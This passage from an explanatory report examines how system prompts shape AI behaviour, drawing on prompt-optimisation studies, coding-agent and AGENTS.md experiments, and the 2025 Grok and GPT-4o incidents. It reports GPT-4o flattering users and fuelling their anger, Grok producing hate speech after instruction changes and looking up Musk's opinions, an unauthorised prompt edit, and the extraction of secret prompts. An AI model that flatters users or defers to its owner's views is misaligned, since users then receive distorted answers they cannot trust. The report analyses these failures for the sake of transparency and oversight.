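| Qwen3-32B | Written lessons | $4 | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 |
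| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Written lessons | $18 | 80.0 → 82.7 | 67.9 → 73.3 |

DeepSeek's model is about 20 times larger and started out ahead. The two 32-billion-parameter models started at a similar level. Weight training raised one model's score on the 2024 problems by 37 points, while the lessons raised the other's by 4. The table supports renting a strong model and giving it a few lessons over training a weak one, but it also shows that weight training can teach a model far more than lessons can.

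Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, even though they include GEPA's lead author. They write that changing the context alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. Their method alternates between running GEPA and doing reinforcement learning with the improved prompts. Afterwards they tested the new prompts and the new weights separately. On a hard version of HoVer, the new prompts alone gave 10.6%, the new weights alone 11.6%, and both together 21.2%. On mathematics, almost all of the improvement from 20.0% to 47.2% came from the weights.

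Prompts had an advantage early in training. The model almost never solved an artificial path-finding task, so reinforcement learning alone had few successes to learn from and made no progress for about 250 steps. The combined method began improving after about 50 steps because GEPA could use information about where each attempt had gone wrong.

Weight training also changed the models more than necessary. At the same performance, the combined method kept the model's output probabilities up to 70% closer to the original model's. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, a model could no longer learn the HoVer task, while one trained with the combined method still could. But both methods had similar accuracy on other subjects, so these results aren't evidence that weight training damaged existing skills.

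### Searching for a manner instead of a result

Nearly all these studies optimise success at a task, so they provide little evidence about whether a search can give an agent a particular character. A medical experiment by Lin and colleagues is more relevant. In each of three rounds, an expert commented on ten conversations. Three other experts then compared the agents' replies for safety, professionalism and fluency. In general medicine, they preferred the optimised agent to HuatuoGPT-II, a model fine-tuned on medical data, in 86.7% of comparisons. The preference was much weaker in traditional Chinese medicine, which is probably rarer in the training text. However, the optimised agent ran on GPT-4o mini and HuatuoGPT-II has only 7 billion parameters, so the prompt explains only part of the preference.

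These searches also maximise their scores, whereas calibration means hitting a target. A company that wants a formality of 0.6 could score each reply by how close it is to 0.6, and GEPA would need no other change. It is harder to search for a prompt that produces a citation in half of all replies, because a rate can't be judged from one conversation. The program would have to score whole batches, and GEPA would lose the conversation-by-conversation comparison it uses to choose its next prompt.

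A search will also accept prompts with any side effect that its score doesn't measure. PUPA's score accounts for one such side effect by combining answer quality with the amount of personal data leaked. A prompt that protects the data by giving useless answers therefore loses some of the score it gains for privacy.

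## Evidence from deployed systems and their users

Side effects that a company misses in testing can appear once the public uses the product. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had two such episodes in 2025, each after small changes to its instructions. The episodes leave little doubt that a few lines of text can have large effects in real use, but it is much less clear which lines mattered, because xAI changed several things at once and published only some of the changes.

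### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. In a statement that Neowin reproduced, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. xAI said the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" (quoted by IT-Online). xAI did not name the person responsible or publish the wording.

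That person had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to make its checks stricter, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar incident in February, when a prompt change briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation.

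The May episode is good evidence of reach, because the behaviour was so odd that only the new instruction is likely to explain it. It also looks like a failure of independence, but we can't be sure without the missing text. Grok may have applied a narrow instruction far too widely, or it may have correctly followed an instruction to raise the subject everywhere.

The July episode is harder to interpret. The table combines xAI's own account, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, with news reports by Czopek (2025) and Fortune (2025) and edits to the published prompt reproduced in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026).

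| Date | Changes to the instructions | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 July | xAI tells Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | A code update adds a set of old instructions | |
| 8 July | | Grok praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler"; xAI suspends its replies, 16 hours after the code update |
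| 9 July | xAI deletes the line on politically incorrect claims | xAI launches a new model, Grok 4 |
| 12 July | xAI adds a similar line that also mentions "fair and rational criticisms" | xAI apologises and explains the cause |
| 15 July | xAI deletes a line that allowed vulgarity, and tells Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI | |

xAI found the cause by ablation. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the three lines that the company identified. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together, according to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

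This mechanism is plausible and explains why the effect depended so much on who was talking to the bot. But xAI gave no figures, and its ablation doesn't rule out a contribution from the other instructions. The published line on politically incorrect claims may have been harmful only in combination with the three old instructions.

The company and its owner also gave different accounts of the model's role. xAI said in its apology, reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. Both accounts could be right, because the old instructions may have triggered behaviour that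 the model had learned in training.

Grok 4 then sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering contentious questions. No instruction called for this, and The Decoder points out that the system prompt directed the model to look for sources representing all sides. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and so looked up what its maker thought. The company responded with the prompt change of 15 July. Within two weeks, xAI had used the prompt to shift Grok's politics, caused a scandal through other instructions, and edited the prompt again to correct this fault.

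### Replaying Grok's old prompts

The New York Times came closest to a controlled experiment on these changes. It put 41 political questions, written by the research organisation NORC, to Grok through xAI's API, using system prompts that xAI had deployed at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises the results. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with its May prompt declined to answer without neutral statistics, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

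By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025). xAI could therefore reach some of the positions Musk wanted, but its instructions didn't move all of Grok's views in the same direction. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers.

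Replaying the prompts removes some of the confusion in the public episodes, because each version is tested with the same questions and without a thread of provocative posts. For the same reason, it can't show how Grok behaved on X. A replay of the published prompts also can't recreate what happened on 8 July. Willison found that the line about offending people was missing from the published history, which xAI's staff updated by hand.

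### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had the opposite problem a few weeks before Grok's May episode. On 25 April, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had given a thumbs-up, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

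Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

This shows that in an emergency, a company can change a prompt before a new or old model is ready. OpenAI published no measurements of the model between Sunday night and the rollback, so it's unclear how much of the flattery the new instruction removed. The company evidently didn't consider the instruction a sufficient fix, since in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it planned to refine both its training and its system prompts.

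A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the system prompt of the faulty version and compared it with the one in use after the rollback. Fortune (2025) reported that the comparison allowed him to identify changes that could have caused the flattery. But the weights had also changed, and OpenAI had edited the prompt as a remedy. A difference between the two prompts could be part of the cause, part of the remedy or neither, so outsiders could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

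### Swapping the prompts of coding agents

Coding agents provide better-controlled evidence from 2026, because they leave a record of every step and a program can check whether their code works. In February, two practitioners, Breunig and a co-author, compared the system prompts of six agents in *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*. They then ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the same programming problems with two prompts, one from Claude Code and one from OpenAI's Codex.

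Switching the prompt immediately changed how the model worked. With the Codex prompt, it read the documentation first and then wrote its solution in one go, whereas with the Claude Code prompt it tried something, saw what broke and fixed it. This difference held across many problems, which is good evidence that a prompt can control an agent's working style.

Breunig and the co-author also conclude that the prompt determines whether an agent reaches the best performance its model allows. Their test doesn't support this, because every combination of model and prompt solved every problem. Harder problems might have shown whether one style of prompt works better. The test also used extracted copies of the prompts, though coding software often assembles its instructions from pieces that vary with the task.

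The six prompts show what their writers were trying to correct. Several include instructions not to fill the code with comments, and several include instructions in capital letters to run independent tool calls at the same time. Breunig calls this "fighting the weights". These instructions resemble the old rule on comments that Anthropic later dropped from Claude Code, which suggests that much of a commercial prompt consists of fixes for one generation of models.

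### Whether repository instructions help

Programmers add their own instructions in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of each session. The file might describe the project's layout, its style rules and the commands for running tests. More than 60,000 public code repositories had such a file by early 2026, and AI companies recommend using one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files help agents. They collected 138 programming tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Four agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with a file written by a language model, and with no file. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard benchmark, with a generated file or without one. An attempt succeeded if the agent's code passed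 all the tests.

Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 2% on the new tasks and 0.5% on SWE-bench, which could also be chance. Compared directly, developers' files did better than generated ones (p = 0.038). The table shows the average cost per attempt on the 138 tasks, in dollars.

| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
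|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The increase averages 23% for generated files and 19% for developers' files. (Gloaguen and colleagues give 19% as the maximum for developers' files, but by their own figures GPT-5.2's cost rose by 42%.)

When a file was present, the agents ran more tests, read more of the project and used its special tools more. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when no file did. Part of that gap must come from the projects themselves, since a file is more likely to mention uv if the project uses it, but the comparison with and without a file also shows that the instructions changed the agents' behaviour. The extra work cost money without producing noticeably more correct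 solutions.

Descriptions of the project's layout didn't help agents find the relevant files any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files and limiting those written by people to requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere. But their measure misses one of the main reasons for having such a file, which is to get agents to follow the team's conventions. Code can pass every test and still break those conventions, so a file that improved only the style would have looked useless.

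A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), also found no gain in correctness. Khatri ran each task three times without a file, with the file always in the prompt, and with a set of reference pages that the agent could consult on demand.

| Condition | Claude Code (15 tasks) | Codex (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| File always in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
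| Pages to consult | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Khatri calculates that an experiment with 17 tasks would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks. What went wrong in the near misses is more informative. In one, the agent built all of a difficult optimisation but introduced a subtle bug, which a page of project conventions would not have prevented.

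One file did contain a warning that the agent needed, which was that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. Codex showed no such saving. Khatri noticed Claude Code's saving only after looking at the data, and the times come from five tasks, so the result needs repeating.

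Other researchers have reported savings. Khatri cites Lulla and others (2026) as finding that AGENTS.md files reduced running time and output. Khatri suggests that studies disagree because they use different agents, and a task that is borderline for one agent can be trivial or hopeless for another. Six of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for exactly one of the two agents, so agents do differ in this way. This explains the conflict with Gloaguen and colleagues less convincingly, because Khatri describes their study as one of Claude agents, but they also tested Codex and Qwen Code.

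### When the system prompt describes the user

Companies also put information about users in the system prompt, where users can't see it. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested what difference this placement makes. They asked six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write 200 words about each of 50 demographic groups. The researchers also told the model that the reader belonged to one of these groups, either in the system prompt ("You are talking to...") or in the user's message ("I am...").

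A separate program scored how negative each description was. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score when the model describes group $j$ to a reader from group $i$. The bias for group $j$ is

$$B_j = \max_i s_{ij} - \min_i s_{ij},$$

which is 0 if every reader gets an equally negative or positive description. The table shows how much higher the average bias was with the information in the system prompt.

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
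|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

When the system prompt identified the reader as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists perpetuate inequality and the exploitation of workers. When the user's message gave that information instead, the model described centrists as pragmatists who draw on both sides.

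The researchers attribute such differences to position, but the two prompts also differed in content. The system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. That sentence alone could make a model write like a partisan. A fair test of position would put identical text in both places. Eliav did this with writing rules and found that moving them had no consistent effect, though that is weak evidence about demographic information.

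A second experiment asked the models to rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. Neumann and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which for rankings without ties is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four transplant cases A, B, C, D when the user's message gave the user's race as Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. Only B and C changed order, so one of the six pairs was reversed and $\tau = (5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. In five of the six models, stating the group in the system prompt moved rankings further from those given with no group than stating it in the user's message did. The same extra sentence was present in this experiment, so the result has the same weakness.

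The models date from 2024, but the practical concern still applies. A user who received the second ranking could not know that a hidden description had influenced it.

### What users want to know

Neumann, Pi and Singh studied what system prompts contain and how people feel about them. They collected 1,309 prompts from company publications and public collections, and sorted the contents into seven topics, such as the AI's role, its communication style and its safety rules. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues note that more than 90% of the prompts include instructions about role and identity. However, 1,107 of the prompts are for single-purpose chatbots, such as a German teacher for beginners, and all of these come from one public collection, so the sample isn't a cross-section of commercial products.

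The researchers then surveyed 109 English-speaking people, most of whom used AI at least several times a week. Only 12% hadn't known that system prompts existed. After reading examples, 68% definitely wanted some transparency about them, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when the AI gives legal or medical advice. Respondents were most comfortable with safety instructions and least comfortable with instructions that give the AI a role.

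Most participants (79%) also wanted some control, but only 8% wanted to edit the prompt freely. More wanted to set preferences or choose from ready-made options. Several worried about breaking something, and one did not want "to act as a developer for the AI".

Neumann and colleagues measured only whether people said they wanted transparency, not whether they would use it. They cite research showing that most users never change default settings, so many might never open a published prompt. Participants also recognized reasons not to publish prompts. Security risks were a valid argument for 73% of them, and the risk of misuse was for 57%.

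### Publishing prompts or keeping them private

Operators have reason to keep their prompts secret. A published prompt may help attackers find gaps in the safety rules, and it gives competitors the results of expensive testing. Microsoft's suggested prompt for developers using OpenAI's models instructs the model to treat its rules as "confidential and permanent" and decline to discuss them.

Keeping prompts secret gives limited protection because people extract them anyway. By July 2025, the most popular GitHub collection of extracted prompts had 65,900 stars (bookmarks). Attackers can therefore often work from a leaked copy, while ordinary users have no reliable version. This weakens the security argument for secrecy but doesn't refute it, since extraction takes effort and the copy may be incomplete or out of date.

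The strongest reason for publishing prompts is that it helps people trace a behaviour to its source. When Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions, outsiders could see that its prompt contained no instruction to do so. The Times could replay old prompts because it knew their text. Without the text, users may mistake a company's instruction for the model's own judgement, or blame the company for a habit that came from training. In a post that Willison reproduces, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin gave the simpler reason that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do.

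Publishing a prompt isn't enough to show what it does, because its effect also depends on the model. Neumann and colleagues recommend continued testing and a log of every change that records who made it, when, why and with what expected effect. They also suggest showing most users a short summary, with the full text available in the settings. This would suit both the 27% of their participants who wanted complete prompts and the 23% who wanted summaries.

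Such a log need not make every safety rule public, because an independent auditor could see the parts that the company withholds. But it has to record everything the model received, including text that other software adds. Willison recommends that xAI update its public record automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. This would still have missed the old instructions of 7 July if the record covered only the main prompt file and not the code that added them.
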